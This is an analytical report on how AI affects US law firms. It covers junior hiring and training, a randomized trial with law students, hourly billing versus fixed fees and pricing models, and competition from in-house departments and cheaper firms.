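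The next class may be larger. In the 2025 recruiting cycle, total offers for summer 2026 rose by 0.4 percent and the share that students accepted rose from 49 to 52 percent, which implies about 6 percent more accepted places (1.004 × 52 ÷ 49 ≈ 1.065). The total is a better guide to how many students will get jobs than the median number of offers per office, which fell to a record low of four. Leipold treats that fall as a sign that firms are slowing down, but the median can fall while the total rises if a few big offices make more offers and many small ones make fewer.

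The class that firms recruited in 2026 will be the most informative so far, because firms had by then used AI agents on real work. NALP asked firms about this class in its *2026 Survey of Legal Employers on Summer Program Recruiting* (2026), which closed in August, but it has not yet published the results. Firms could respond to AI faster by not offering jobs to their summer students, but the steady 97 percent offer rate through 2025 shows that they had not started doing so.

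### Other reasons to hire fewer graduates

Overhiring after the pandemic is a good explanation for the early part of the slowdown. The Am Law 200 hired 9,247 new graduates in 2021, about 23 percent more than their average over the next four years. Firms then had more associates than they needed (TaxProf Blog, 2025), while client demand slowed. But this explanation is weaker for later years. SurePoint finds that only about half of new associates stay at a firm for three years, so much of the 2021 surplus had left by 2025.

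Hiring by practice area also suggests that the business cycle is the main cause of the decline. The Am Law 200 firms hired 1,137 graduates of the 14 top-ranked law schools into corporate practice in 2021 and 649 in 2025, while litigation hiring fell only slightly from its 2021 peak. AI can review documents for a lawsuit as well as for an acquisition, so if it were the main cause, litigation hiring should have fallen more. A drop in deal work after an unusually busy 2021 better explains this pattern.

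Recruiting has also moved earlier. Firms made 85 percent of their summer offers before July in 2025, compared with 34 percent in 2024. A firm that has to commit earlier knows less about how much work it will have and sees fewer of each student's grades, so it may offer fewer places and fill any gaps later. But the shift to earlier recruiting came too late to affect the class of 2025, whose members already had their summer offers.

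Many firms now seem to prefer experienced associates, including those hired from other firms, known as laterals. Laterals need less training, and firms can charge more for their time. NALP's *Lateral Hiring Across U.S. Law Firms Sees Robust Growth in 2025* (2026) reports that lateral associate hiring rose by 17.1 percent. Part of that rise was a recovery, since in SurePoint's data the Am Law 200 hired 7,852 lateral associates in 2025, compared with 10,400 in 2021. A lateral hire also usually leaves a vacancy at another firm, so more lateral hiring doesn't necessarily mean more jobs for associates.

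AI could be one cause of this preference for experienced associates, so it is hard to treat the preference as a rival to the AI explanation. If AI does more of the drafting and firms need people to check it, they will want associates with a few years' experience. Firm Prospects lists legal technology as one of several possible reasons for the shift, along with office attendance rules and exams that make it easier to move between states.

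Government cuts reduced the number of new graduates taking federal jobs, apart from court clerkships, from nearly 1,100 to about 690, which left more people competing for other work. The cuts also led experienced lawyers to leave, which gave firms an alternative to hiring graduates. Firm Prospects found that departures from the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission more than tripled in 2025. But the federal hiring freeze began in January 2025, long after firms had chosen their summer students for 2024, so it can explain little of the fall in large firms' hiring from the class of 2025.

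Artificial Lawyer's *New Associate Hiring is Flat* (2026) calls it odd that the Am Law 200 grew so much without hiring more graduates, and concludes that AI probably now plays some part, although the flat trend began before firms used AI widely. But revenue can grow because rates rise, and a firm with the same hours to fill needs about the same number of associates. Hours at the largest firms were nearly flat in 2025.

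For the class of 2025, AI was probably a minor cause at most. Its effect on later classes is not yet known, and measuring it will require comparing firms that use AI heavily with similar firms that don't.

### Cuts that firms attribute to AI

Some law firms have said that AI lets them employ fewer people. Clifford Chance and Baker McKenzie, two of the world's largest, both cited AI when they cut business staff, who work in areas such as finance, marketing and human resources. These cuts are weak evidence that AI is replacing lawyers, although people often use them to support that claim.

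Law firms would probably cut business staff before associates even if AI were equally good at both kinds of work. A firm doesn't bill clients for an accountant's hours, so if AI halves the time needed to prepare invoices, the firm can save a salary without losing revenue. But a firm that bills by the hour loses income when AI halves the time an associate needs for a memo.

The Australian firm MinterEllison cut its graduate intake from more than 100 to 72 and linked the cut to AI, according to LawFuel's *MinterEllison Slashing Graduate Jobs* (2026), which draws on a report in the Australian Financial Review. LawFuel reports that rival firms attribute their smaller intakes to seasonal variation or overhiring after the pandemic.

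The firm's statement is evidence of what its managers believe, or at least want others to believe, but it does not show that AI had already reduced the work available to graduates. A firm that expects less business may prefer to describe a smaller intake as a sign of progress. Rivals that worry about alarming students have an incentive to play down AI's role in any cuts of their own. More convincing evidence would include a fall in hours spent on the tasks that graduates used to do, while the firm's total workload did not fall.

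LawFuel's *BigLaw Is Hiring Engineers While Cutting Junior Lawyers* (2026) describes a different kind of substitution, of engineers for junior lawyers. The US firm Cooley is recruiting for 14 technology jobs at its new AI subsidiary, and several other large firms are looking for similar people. LawFuel compares this with the fall of 538 in graduate hiring at the largest firms. The engineers may one day reduce the need for juniors. But firms made most of their summer offers to the class of 2025 in 2023, about three years before Cooley's recruiting, so that recruiting can't explain the fall.

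### How juniors learn

Even if firms keep hiring juniors, AI could change what they learn. An associate who reads 200 supply contracts learns what a normal liability clause looks like, which later helps them spot an unusual one. Clients have unintentionally paid for much of this training because it comes with the work. If AI reads the contracts, the associate loses that practice, and the firm may have to pay for the training itself.

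Roberts and Wilkins say expertise in a field is the scarcest requirement for using AI well, and they fear the profession will lose it. Someone has to know enough to see that a polished draft is wrong. Firms could end up with no way to develop more of the experienced lawyers they need to check their AI tools.

Whether that happens depends partly on how much associates learn from routine work. They probably learn more from their first 50 contracts than from the next 150, so they might lose little if AI did most of the later ones. AI could also help them learn by explaining an unfamiliar clause immediately, when a partner might take days to reply. Until recently, there was almost no experimental evidence on either possibility in law.

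### The 2026 Minnesota trial

Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning* summarises a randomized trial that four University of Minnesota professors ran with about 100 second- and third-year law students. The professors expected that students who used AI to learn an area of law would understand it less well afterwards. All the tasks concerned the obscure question of when restrictions on the use of personal property, as opposed to land, bind later owners.

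Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who commented on a draft of the paper, describes the four steps:

| Task | Time limit | AI group | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Combine five sources into a memo explaining the legal rule | 75 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | No AI |
| Answer six multiple-choice questions without notes | 10 minutes | No AI | No AI |
| Apply the rule to a client's problem, using the first memo | 60 minutes | No AI | No AI |
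| Revise the second memo | 20 minutes | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro |

On the first task, students with AI finished faster and produced work that was 50 to 70 percent better. They showed no loss of understanding on the multiple-choice questions, and they did better than the control group on the client's problem, which both groups worked on without AI. In the last task, weaker memos improved and some stronger ones got worse.

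Daniel Schwarcz, one of the professors, told Law360 (*In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning*) that AI had helped students understand the legal framework and the sources. That may be true, but the study's design allows a simpler explanation. While working on the client's problem, students could consult the memos they had written in the first task. The AI group's memos were better and written partly by AI, so those students still had some of AI's help after the researchers took the tool away, and they could have done better without understanding more.

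The closed-book questions are a cleaner test of understanding, but there were only six. If each group had 50 students, and every student had a 60 percent chance of getting each question right, the margin of error on the difference between the groups' average scores would be about half a question. The trial could therefore rule out a large loss of understanding but could easily miss a small one.

It also tested whether students had learned this particular rule, not whether they had learned to work out a rule from several sources. To test that skill, the researchers would have to give both groups new sources and no AI. A student who let Gemini combine the sources might remember the resulting rule well and still struggle to work one out alone.

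One session can't show what years of using AI would do. The professors warn that lawyers who rely on it for a long time could lose skills, or never develop them. Their students had already had at least a year of law school to learn to read cases, while future associates may have used AI since their first week. So the trial is good evidence against the idea that using AI once stops people from thinking, but weak evidence on whether a firm can give its routine work to AI and still train good lawyers.

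### Who pays for training

Some firms have started to pay for training directly. Ropes & Gray lets first-year associates count roughly 400 hours of learning and experimenting with AI toward their annual hours target, or about 20 percent of it, according to LawFuel's *Ropes & Gray Gives Juniors 400 Hours to Learn AI* (2026). Clients don't pay for these hours. The firm has extended the scheme to trainees and newly qualified lawyers in Europe. It also split summer and first-year associates into 25 teams that competed to build AI tools for the firm's own work.

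At the rate and realization in the earlier example, this could cost the firm about $205,000 per associate (400 hours × $600 × 0.856), almost half its profit on the associate. The cost is lower if the firm lacks enough paid work for its first-years, or if partners would have cut much of the first-years' time from the bill. The scheme teaches people to use AI, but it may do less to replace the judgment that associates used to gain from reading contracts.

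A firm that pays to train junior lawyers may not get the benefit. SurePoint finds that 49 to 54 percent of entry-level associates hired between 2015 and 2022 stayed at their first firm for at least three years. The rest left sooner, often for competitors. A firm can instead hire lawyers whom other firms have trained, but the supply of these lateral hires depends on other firms continuing to hire graduates.

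Roberts and Wilkins suggest that lawyers will move "up" into work that needs more judgment and "out" into neighbouring fields, such as consulting. They admit that people in every disrupted profession may tell themselves this. Their suggestion also doesn't explain how lawyers will reach the higher level if fewer of them start in junior jobs. A firm that hires 100 graduates and keeps half of them for three years has 50 experienced associates. If it hires only 70, it has to keep about 71 percent of them to have as many.

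## Hourly billing and the price of legal services

When a firm charges by the hour, AI can make an associate less profitable by reducing the time a task takes. The client should save the money the firm loses. So far, though, large US firms have kept raising their rates faster than inflation and have also sold more hours. Clients have begun to ask for a share of the savings from AI, but there is little evidence that their bills have fallen.

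### One brief, two ways of charging

Take a brief that needs ten hours of work at $600 an hour. Each hour costs the firm $250 in pay and overhead. The table shows what happens when AI cuts the work to five hours, and compares it with the same brief at a fixed fee of $5,000:

| | Client pays | Firm's cost | Firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hourly, ten hours | $6,000 | $2,500 | $3,500 |
| Hourly, five hours | $3,000 | $1,250 | $1,750 |
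| Fixed fee, ten hours | $5,000 | $2,500 | $2,500 |
| Fixed fee, five hours | $5,000 | $1,250 | $3,750 |

With hourly billing the client gets the whole benefit and the firm's profit halves, while with the fixed fee the client pays the same and the firm's profit rises by half. The hourly firm would have to charge $950 an hour to keep its profit, or $1,200 to keep its revenue. Thomson Reuters doubts that clients are ready for a $2,000 hourly bill from an associate, even for work that used to take ten hours.

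The table assumes that the firm's costs fall with the hours worked. Associates' salaries don't, so the profit under hourly billing drops to $500 if the five saved hours go unused. If the firm sells those hours to another client at $600 each, it earns as much as before and the first client still saves $3,000. Faster work therefore threatens a firm that bills by the hour most when it doesn't have enough other work to fill the saved time.

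A fixed fee is also risky for the firm, which would make no profit on a brief that took 20 hours. The firm might have to lower the $5,000 fee too, because a client who learns that the work now takes five hours can ask why it should pay more than $3,000.

### Hours that clients already don't pay for

Firms can lose some associate hours without losing revenue, because on average they collect only 85.6 percent of the value of associates' recorded time. At that average, the firm collects $5,136 of the $6,000 recorded for the ten-hour brief, the equivalent of 8.56 hours.

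If AI removes only the 1.44 unpaid hours, the client still pays $5,136. Thomson Reuters calls these unpaid hours a buffer, and they help explain why firms can automate some of their associates' work and stay profitable. But the buffer is small. If AI cuts the brief to seven hours and the client pays for all of them, the firm collects $4,200, or 18 percent less. The law students in the drafting trials saved 12 to 37 percent of their time on most tasks, so the buffer would cover the smallest of those savings but not the largest.

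It may also be smaller than 14.4 percent in practice. A client that refuses to pay because it is short of cash will not pay for faster work either. If firms are using AI mainly to cut time they could not charge for, the share of associates' time that they collect payment for should rise.

### Prices and hours in 2025 and 2026

Worked rates at large and midsize US firms rose an average of 7.3 percent in 2025, more than twice the rate of inflation, while total hours rose 1.9 percent. Three quarterly reports cover the same market into 2026: Thomson Reuters' *Q3 2025 Law Firm Financial Index* (2025) and *2025 Q4 Law Firm Financial Index* (2026), and the Thomson Reuters Institute's *Law Firm Financial Index Q1 2026* (2026).

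| Change from a year earlier | Worked rates | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | +7.4% | +3.9% |
| October–December 2025 | +7.1% | +3.3% |
| January–March 2026 | +7.0% | +2.7% |

Rates again rose steeply in the second quarter of 2026, and hours were on pace for their strongest year since 2021, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *Q2 2026 LFFI* (2026). Law360's *Firm Revenue Climbs 12.4% In First Half Of 2026* reports record rate increases for the half-year. LawFuel's *US Law Firm Revenue Jumps 12.4% in First Half of 2026* (2026) adds that AI-related work helped lift demand and that clients paid more slowly. Zhang and colleagues follow the figures by practice area to the third quarter, and the latest show continued strong demand in litigation and employment law.

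The most expensive firms raised their prices fastest. Worked rates at the Am Law 100 rose by about 9.3 percent in 2025 and 9.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026. Rate growth at midsize firms slowed from 6.0 to 5.3 percent.

The Am Law 100's revenue rose by 13.0 percent in 2025, while hours at 50 of those firms rose by only 0.1 percent. Together with a 9.3 percent rise in rates, the rise in hours implies revenue growth of about 9.4 percent, more than three points below the actual figure. The actual and implied figures are not directly comparable, because the actual revenue includes foreign offices and fees that firms do not charge by the hour. But a separate Citigroup survey of more than 200 firms also shows that most of the growth came from higher rates rather than more hours. In the first nine months of 2025, rates rose by 9.6 percent, hours by 1.9 percent and revenue by 11.3 percent,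 according to Bloomberg Government's *Law Firms Eye Mergers Amid Modest Demand, Citi Finds* (2025).

### How much of this is AI?

Total hours can rise even if AI saves time on each matter. Tariffs, trade disputes and changes in federal regulation sent many clients to their lawyers in 2025, and that extra work could have more than offset a fall in the hours each matter took.

If AI were already cutting hours sharply, billable hours should be growing more slowly in the practices where it works best. Zhang and colleagues compared one model's scores on Harvey's benchmark with billable hours in eight practice areas. Areas with higher scores tended to have weaker growth between 2022 and 2025, but the correlation was only −0.36, which could easily be due to chance with eight areas. Patent litigation hours were 15 percent below their 2019 level in 2025, but they were already 12 percent below it in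 2022.

In the second quarter of 2026, associates and non-equity partners recorded more hours than a year earlier, while equity partners recorded fewer. If AI were mainly taking over junior work, we would expect the opposite, unless firms were also moving work from their most expensive partners to less senior lawyers.

AI is also probably not the main cause of the rate increases, which began to accelerate in 2021, before ChatGPT's release. Inflation briefly outpaced rate growth in 2022, and firms then raised rates to catch up and kept raising them afterward. Thomson Reuters also points to private equity deals, for which the largest firms can charge very high fees. Few firms seem to be arguing that an AI-assisted hour is worth more because it contains less drafting and more analysis, and firm leaders worry more about justifying the rates they already charge.

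### How cheaper competitors could raise premium prices

AI could raise prices at the most expensive law firms while making legal work cheaper to produce. Zhang and colleagues describe one way this could happen, using a model with a premium firm and a lower-priced challenger. Clients let their lawyers use AI on "flexible" matters but forbid it on "restricted" ones, perhaps because the information is confidential or a mistake would have serious consequences. They assume that clients with restricted matters are less sensitive to price.

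When AI improves the challenger's service, some flexible matters leave the premium firm. The clients who stay are, on average, less likely to leave over a price increase, so the firm's most profitable price goes up. If the premium firm does not use AI itself, that price is

**price = cost per hour + 1 ÷ average price sensitivity**

where price sensitivity is the share of hours the firm would lose if it charged one dollar more, averaged over the hours it sells.

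Say that an hour costs the premium firm $500 and that it sells 100 hours of each kind. For each extra $10, it would lose about 1 percent of its restricted hours and 3 percent of its flexible ones. That averages 2 percent per $10, or 0.002 per dollar, so its best price is

$500 + 1 ÷ 0.002 = $1,000

Now AI makes the challenger's service worth $255 an hour more to flexible clients. Solving the model with these numbers leaves the premium firm with about 85 restricted hours and 28 flexible ones. Its average sensitivity falls to 0.0015, and its best price becomes

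$500 + 1 ÷ 0.0015 ≈ $1,167

The price has risen by 17 percent even though the premium firm's service is no better and costs no less to provide. Some restricted clients also leave because of the higher price.

But the firm's profit falls from $100,000 to about $75,000. It charges more because it has lost the clients who made a lower price worthwhile. The model alone therefore cannot explain the largest firms' record profits. Something else must have brought those firms more work, such as the general rise in demand in 2025.

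The result also depends on assumptions that may not hold:

| Assumption | If it is wrong |
|---|---|
| The premium firm charges all clients the same rate. | The firm would charge restricted clients $1,500 and flexible clients $833, and neither price would change when flexible clients left. |
| Clients who forbid AI are less price-sensitive. | If they were more price-sensitive, losing the others would push the price down. |
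| The premium firm does not change its own use of AI. | If it adopted AI, its costs on flexible work would fall and it could win some of that work back. Both effects would lower its price. |
| The total amount of outside work stays the same. | In a growing market, the premium firm's hours could hold steady while its share fell. |

The common rate is the most doubtful of these, because firms negotiate discounts with individual clients. Zhang and colleagues also say that nobody has yet shown that the clients willing to pay the most are more likely to forbid AI.

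Even if the model is right today, the price rise could reverse. If the challenger became good enough for the restricted clients to compare prices as closely as everyone else, the premium firm's most profitable price would fall to $833, below its original level.

### When the average rises but no price does

A firm's average rate can also go up because it has lost cheap work. A firm bills 100 hours at $1,200 and 100 hours at $800, for an average of $1,000. It then loses half of the cheaper hours:

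(100 × $1,200 + 50 × $800) ÷ 150 ≈ $1,067

The average rate has risen by 6.7 percent, although each remaining client's rate is unchanged. Revenue has fallen by 20 percent, from $200,000 to $160,000.

In the premium-pricing model, by contrast, a client who stays pays more for the same hour. The difference matters a great deal to that client, but published averages do not reveal it. The fall in revenue would be a clue in this example, but growth elsewhere can hide it. Compare two firms that both start with the 200 hours above:

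| | Hours and rates a year later | Total hours | Average rate | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm A changes its mix | 150 at $1,200, 50 at $800 | 200 | $1,100 | $220,000 |
| Firm B raises its prices | 100 at $1,320, 100 at $880 | 200 | $1,100 | $220,000 |

Both firms would report flat hours and a 10 percent rise in rates and revenue, which is close to what the largest US firms reported for 2025. To tell the firms apart, a researcher would need to know what the same client paid in each year for the same kind of work by a lawyer of the same seniority.

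A change in mix is unlikely to explain all of the growth in rates, because it can't raise a firm's average rate above the highest rate the firm charges. Another 9.8 percent increase the next year would bring Firm A's average rate to $1,208, which is more than the firm charges anyone. Several years of fast growth in rates must therefore include some real price increases. The share of those increases that comes from less price-sensitive clients, rather than from inflation or strong demand, is unknown.

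The mix of firms a client uses also affects what it pays. Thomson Reuters found that clients spent less per hour on the average legal service in 2025 than in 2024, even though firms' worked rates rose by 7.3 percent. This could happen if clients moved work to cheaper firms. For example, a company might split 200 hours equally between a firm that charges $1,000 an hour and one that charges $600, for an average of $800. The next year, both firms raise their rates by 7 percent, and the company moves 50 hours to the cheaper one. It now pays an average of $749 an hour.

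### Are clients getting the savings?

Some of the largest buyers of legal services say they expect lower bills. Citigroup's global head of legal, Adam Meshel, said he expects the cost per transaction to "come down significantly" if AI has reduced the hours, according to a September Financial Times report quoted in *And it begins…(a good start…)* (2026), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Citigroup has started asking firms that bid for work how much they save with AI. Morgan Stanley is moving much of its outside work to competitive bidding and alternatives to hourly fees, according to LawFuel's *Big Law Firms Have Been Keeping the AI Savings* (2026). Goldman Sachs has asked firms to disclose how much time AI saves them and expects to share in the savings, according to HRD's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay*.

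The demands are spreading. A restructuring partner told the financial news service 9fin that the question comes up in almost every pitch they see. Legal Futures' *Law firms must share AI savings with clients, warn GCs* (2026) reports British in-house lawyers' warning that firms that keep the savings from AI risk losing work. As recently as 2025, surveys found that more than 80 percent of senior in-house lawyers did not require their outside firms to use AI, and most clients did not know whether their firms used it.

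A demand for a discount is weak evidence of a lower price, because discounts come off a list price that firms set themselves. Am Law firms have been giving bigger discounts while raising their list prices even faster. If a firm raises its list price from $1,000 to $1,120 an hour and its discount from 10 to 12 percent, the client still pays 9.5 percent more, about $986 instead of $900.

Under hourly billing, clients should get some of the savings from AI without negotiating for them. In Bloomberg Government's *AI, Billing Emerge as Crossroads for Texas Law Firms and Clients*, two executives at the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright say the firm bills only for the hours it works, so the client benefits from any time that AI saves. But the article notes that it isn't clear whether any large clients are seeing smaller bills, since big firms raised their rates by more than 10 percent in 2025, according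 to Wells Fargo.

Both the executives and the sceptics could be right. If AI cuts the hours on a matter by 6 percent and the firm raises its rates by 7.3 percent, the bill rises by about 1 percent (0.94 × 1.073 ≈ 1.009). The client pays less than it would have for the old number of hours at the new rate, but more than it paid before. Whether AI has left the client better off depends on how much the firm would have raised its rates without AI, which nobody can observe.

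*Law Firms Cash in While Clients Pay More* (Evans, 2025) reports that 79 percent of law firms use AI, that only 6 percent pass the savings on to clients and that 34 percent charge more for AI-assisted work. Axiom, which commissioned the research, supplies lawyers to companies as an alternative to law firms, so it benefits if clients think that firms overcharge. The figures come from a survey of more than 600 senior legal leaders. Many clients do not know how their firms use AI, so some answers may be based on suspicion rather than experience.

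Firms tell clients that the cost of buying AI and training staff leaves them with barely any savings to pass on, according to the consultant Sean Monahan in Law360's *Are Law Firms Losing Money On Generative AI?*. Spending on technology and knowledge management, including the staff who run it, was up 10.6 percent in the first quarter of 2026. This is a reasonable explanation for why firms pass on so little now, but it should weaken with time. Much of the cost of setting up a system is the same whether a firm uses it on ten matters or 10,000. A firm that has already paid for it can profitably take on another matter at a lower price, and will be tempted to if a rival is bidding.

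### How far fixed fees have spread

Alternatives to standard hourly billing, such as fixed fees, subscriptions and fees that depend on the result, together still account for only about a tenth of what companies spend on outside lawyers. In Britain, a growing share of work has fixed or value-based fees, according to LawFuel's *UK Law Firms Are Finally Coming for the Billable Hour* (2026), though hourly billing is still common there.

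Clients and law firms tend to blame each other for the slow pace of change. In-house departments told Thomson Reuters that they want firms to propose new pricing that accounts for AI. Firms complain that when they do, the client's purchasing team divides the fee by the estimated hours and compares the result with last year's rate. If a firm offers the $5,000 brief and admits that it takes five hours, the purchasing team treats the fee as a rate of $1,000 an hour.

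Competitive bidding could lower prices, but moving to fixed fees would not by itself. In the first example, a rival with the same costs could offer the $5,000 brief for $3,000 and still make $1,750. The banks' bidding rules may therefore affect prices more than whether the winning bid is an hourly rate or a fixed sum.

### What lawyers may charge for

Professional rules also limit what lawyers can charge clients, including those who are in no position to bargain. In July 2024 the American Bar Association issued Formal Opinion 512, its first ethics guidance on generative AI. The opinion is advisory, and each state sets its own rules.

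Lawyers who bill by the hour may charge only for the time they actually spend. LawNext (2024) reports the opinion's example of a lawyer who spends 15 minutes entering information into an AI tool that drafts a pleading. The lawyer may charge for those 15 minutes and for the time spent reviewing the draft, but not for the hours the pleading would have taken without AI. Lawyers also generally may not bill clients for learning to use the tool.

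If AI cuts the ten-hour brief to five hours, a firm on an hourly contract can therefore bill only $3,000. It can still try to negotiate a higher rate for the next brief, as long as the fee is reasonable. The opinion prevents hidden overcharging, but not the open rate increases that have offset some of clients' savings.

The guidance on fixed fees is more controversial. Under it, charging the same flat fee as before may be unreasonable if AI lets a lawyer finish much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* accepts the hourly rule but argues that the opinion is wrong about fixed fees. A Thomson Reuters commentary also raises concerns about the opinion's treatment of fees, but the company sells AI tools to law firms and so has an interest in firms keeping the savings.

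The critics have a good point about incentives. A client who agrees to a fixed fee buys a finished brief, and the lawyer takes the risk that it needs 20 hours. If lawyers bear the loss when work runs over but must return the gain when it goes quickly, they have little reason to offer fixed fees or invest in working faster. But someone who hires a lawyer once for a simple will might not know that the work now takes 20 minutes, and might have no other quote to compare. The word "may" allows that person to be treated differently from a bank that has put the work out to bid.

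### Will hourly billing end?

The best argument that hourly billing will end is that AI gives both firms and clients a growing reason to abandon it. On the original brief, a firm that adopts AI and keeps billing at $600 an hour sees its profit halve unless it can fill the saved time with other work. If it instead charges a fixed fee of $5,000, its profit is $3,750, compared with $3,500 before AI, and the client pays $1,000 less than before. The more time AI saves, the more hourly billing discourages a firm from using it, and the more a faster competitor with fixed prices can gain.

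Hourly bills also give clients a poor idea of what they are buying. In Bloomberg Government's *AI’s Promise for Clients Isn’t Lower Bills, It’s Better Outcomes* (2026), the lawyer Justin Daniels and the consultant Linda Orton describe contract clauses that one of them prepared with AI for a company selling AI agents. They say the work took a fraction of the usual time and covered issues that might otherwise have been missed, but the client saw only a smaller invoice. They want firms to charge for results on complex work and let clients keep much of the saving on routine work. This arrangement would suit law firms, since the firm decides which work counts as complex, but charging by time does have the weakness they describe.

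One argument that hourly billing will last is that legal work is hard to price in advance. A firm can estimate the cost of reviewing 500 similar leases, but it can't know how many motions the other side will file in a lawsuit, so a fixed fee would have to include a large margin for that risk. Hours also give in-house lawyers something to audit, even if they are a poor measure of value. *AI Adoption Pushes Law Firms Toward Alternative Fees*, an article from Legal.io, notes that people have predicted the end of the billable hour for decades, and that most firms expect gradual change.

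The aftermath of the 2008 financial crisis supports this view. Clients had far more bargaining power than they do now. They examined bills closely and refused to pay for a larger share of the hours billed, and annual rate increases fell from 5–6 percent to about 2 percent for most of a decade. Yet clients got these better prices without replacing hourly billing.

Unlike a recession, AI changes how long legal work takes. A client that negotiates a lower rate after a crisis still pays for roughly the same number of hours. But when AI cuts a task from ten hours to 20 minutes, firms will find it hard to charge for it by time. Fixed fees will therefore probably spread first in routine, high-volume work, where AI saves the most time and firms can predict their costs. Hourly billing seems likely to last longest in large disputes and unusual deals. In a LexisNexis survey cited by LawFuel, 94 percent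 of lawyers said they use AI for legal work, but only 55 percent expected it to change how firms bill.

For now, firms have little reason to change their pricing quickly. Early in 2026, Thomson Reuters forecast that demand would shrink by the middle of the year, but it stayed strong, and busy firms can sell the hours that AI saves. Clients will have more leverage when demand falls, because a firm with idle associates is more likely to accept a lower price than to lose the work.

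## Competition among in-house departments, law firms and AI-based providers

A company that thinks its law firm charges too much can ask for a discount, do the work in-house, send it to a cheaper firm or hire one of the new providers that build their service around AI. In the United States, work is moving from the largest firms to smaller ones, as it was before language models arrived. There is little sign of a new shift to in-house lawyers, and the AI-based providers are growing from a very small base.

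### When doing the work in-house pays

Doing legal work in-house has a fixed cost. The company needs software, someone to supervise the work and people who know the subject, whether it handles ten contracts a year or 1,000. Zhang and colleagues express the choice as a threshold:

**q\* = F ÷ (outside price − inside cost)**

F is the yearly fixed cost, and the outside price and inside cost are per hour of work. If the company needs more than q\* hours a year, in-house work is cheaper. In the example below, an "hour" means the amount of work that took an hour before AI, so faster work lowers the cost per hour.

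| | Fixed cost | Inside cost | Outside price | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $300,000 | $200 | $600 | 750 hours |
| The company adopts AI | $240,000 | $150 | $600 | 533 hours |
| Outside firms then cut their price | $240,000 | $150 | $450 | 800 hours |

A company that needs 600 hours of legal work a year would at first pay a law firm $360,000. After adopting AI, it would do the work in-house for $330,000. Once law firms cut their prices, it would go back to using one, for $270,000. The company saves the most after the work returns to a law firm, so the amount of work that moves in-house is a poor measure of how much clients gain.

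Outside firms would have to lower their price to $470 to bring the threshold back to 750 hours. So far they have raised prices instead, by an average of 7.3 percent in 2025. An increase of that size would lower the threshold further, to about 486 hours.

The threshold applies to one kind of work at a time. A retailer that signs 2,000 supplier contracts a year but rarely gets sued might review the contracts itself and hire a firm for the lawsuits. The formula also assumes that in-house and outside work are equally good, and it leaves out who pays for a mistake. A client can sue its law firm for a negligent review, but it usually bears the cost of its own lawyer's error.

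Companies now have more tools to choose from. In October, Microsoft launched a legal version of its Copilot assistant for tasks such as contract review and drafting. Microsoft was the fourth large AI company in five months to build products for lawyers (Ambrogi, 2026, *Microsoft Launches Copilot for Legal*). Specialised software can still be expensive. Harvey has more than 3,000 customers and over $400 million in annual recurring revenue (Ambrogi, 2026, *Harvey Raises Another $550M At A $15.5B Valuation*). That is about $133,000 per customer, more than half the $240,000 fixed cost in the example. The average includes large law firms, so a typical company may pay much less.

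### Are lawyers moving in-house?

Zhang and colleagues used US census surveys to see where lawyers work. In 2010, 22.8 percent of privately employed lawyers worked outside the legal services industry, mostly as in-house lawyers. The share was 28.7 percent in 2019 and 29.0 percent in 2024, so most of the rise came before ChatGPT.

Whether 29.0 percent is high or low depends on the trend used for comparison. It is about three points below a continuation of the 2010–2019 trend, but two points above a continuation of the flatter 2016–2022 trend. The figures also leave out partners and self-employed lawyers. With them included, the in-house share rose more, from 19.8 percent in 2019 to 21.2 percent in 2024.

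A second comparison looks within states, at the ratio of in-house to law firm lawyers. By 2024 it was 0.036 log points higher than in 2019, or about 4 percent, with a standard error of 0.050. The 95 percent confidence interval is

0.036 ± 1.96 × 0.050 = −0.062 to 0.134

which is anything from a 6 percent fall to a 14 percent rise. Applied to the national share of 28.7 percent, that range runs from about 27 to 31 percent. The estimate is therefore compatible with no change, but also with a shift large enough to matter to law firms.

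Zhang and colleagues also checked whether industries that use more AI hired more in-house lawyers, and found no relationship. This result is even less precise, since a ten-point increase in AI use could go with anything from roughly a 23 percent fall to a 20 percent rise in the employment of in-house lawyers. The measure of AI use also covers the whole business, so a company that uses AI only in its warehouses counts as a user.

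Even a precise employment figure could fail to show work moving in-house. The 600 hours in the example are about a third of one lawyer's year, and an in-house lawyer who saves time with AI could take them on without the company hiring anyone. The data also end in 2024, before companies could use today's AI agents.

Spending is a useful second check, because a company that brings work in-house should pay law firms less. In 2025, US law firms' revenue from business customers, adjusted for inflation in legal fees, was 5.5 percent above its pre-pandemic trend, so companies as a group have not cut back on outside lawyers. They might have bought even more without AI, since demand was unusually strong that year.

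### From the largest firms to midsize ones

The clearest movement is between law firms. In the second half of 2025, hours grew by nearly 5 percent at midsize firms and by less than 2 percent at the Am Law 100, according to Thomson Reuters' *The economics of legal work in a $1,000 rate environment*. The gap between the top and bottom of the market was the widest since the global financial crisis. Since January 2023, headcount has grown by more than 6 percent at the average midsize firm and by 3 percent at the Am Law 100.

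Price is an obvious reason for companies to move work away from the largest firms, which now charge more than $1,000 an hour on average, while other firms charge around $600. Moving 100 hours of work to a cheaper firm saves about 40 percent if that firm needs no more time. To match that saving without lowering its rate, the expensive firm would have to do the work in about 60 hours, a bigger time saving than AI produced on most tasks in the drafting trials.

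A gap in growth rates changes market shares slowly. Suppose the largest firms sell 100 million hours a year and midsize firms sell 50 million. If the largest firms grow 2 percent in a year and midsize firms grow 5 percent, the largest firms' share of the combined hours falls from 66.7 to 66.0 percent. Some of the gap may also come from midsize firms' existing clients needing more help, not from work moving between firms.

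Zhang and colleagues point out that companies were already dividing their legal work among cheaper and more expensive suppliers well before generative AI, and cite 2010 research on the practice. AI could be speeding up this shift by helping smaller firms do work that used to need a large team, but widening price differences could produce the same pattern without AI.

Some evidence suggests that the firms with the most to gain from AI use it more. Zhang and colleagues compared the revenue of 41 large firms with their tiers in a survey by the careers guide Chambers Associate, which sorts firms into four tiers by how well they have integrated AI. Firms in the top tier averaged $1.30 million in revenue per lawyer, compared with $1.61 million in the bottom tier. Lower tiers correlated with higher revenue per lawyer (correlation 0.32, p = 0.04).

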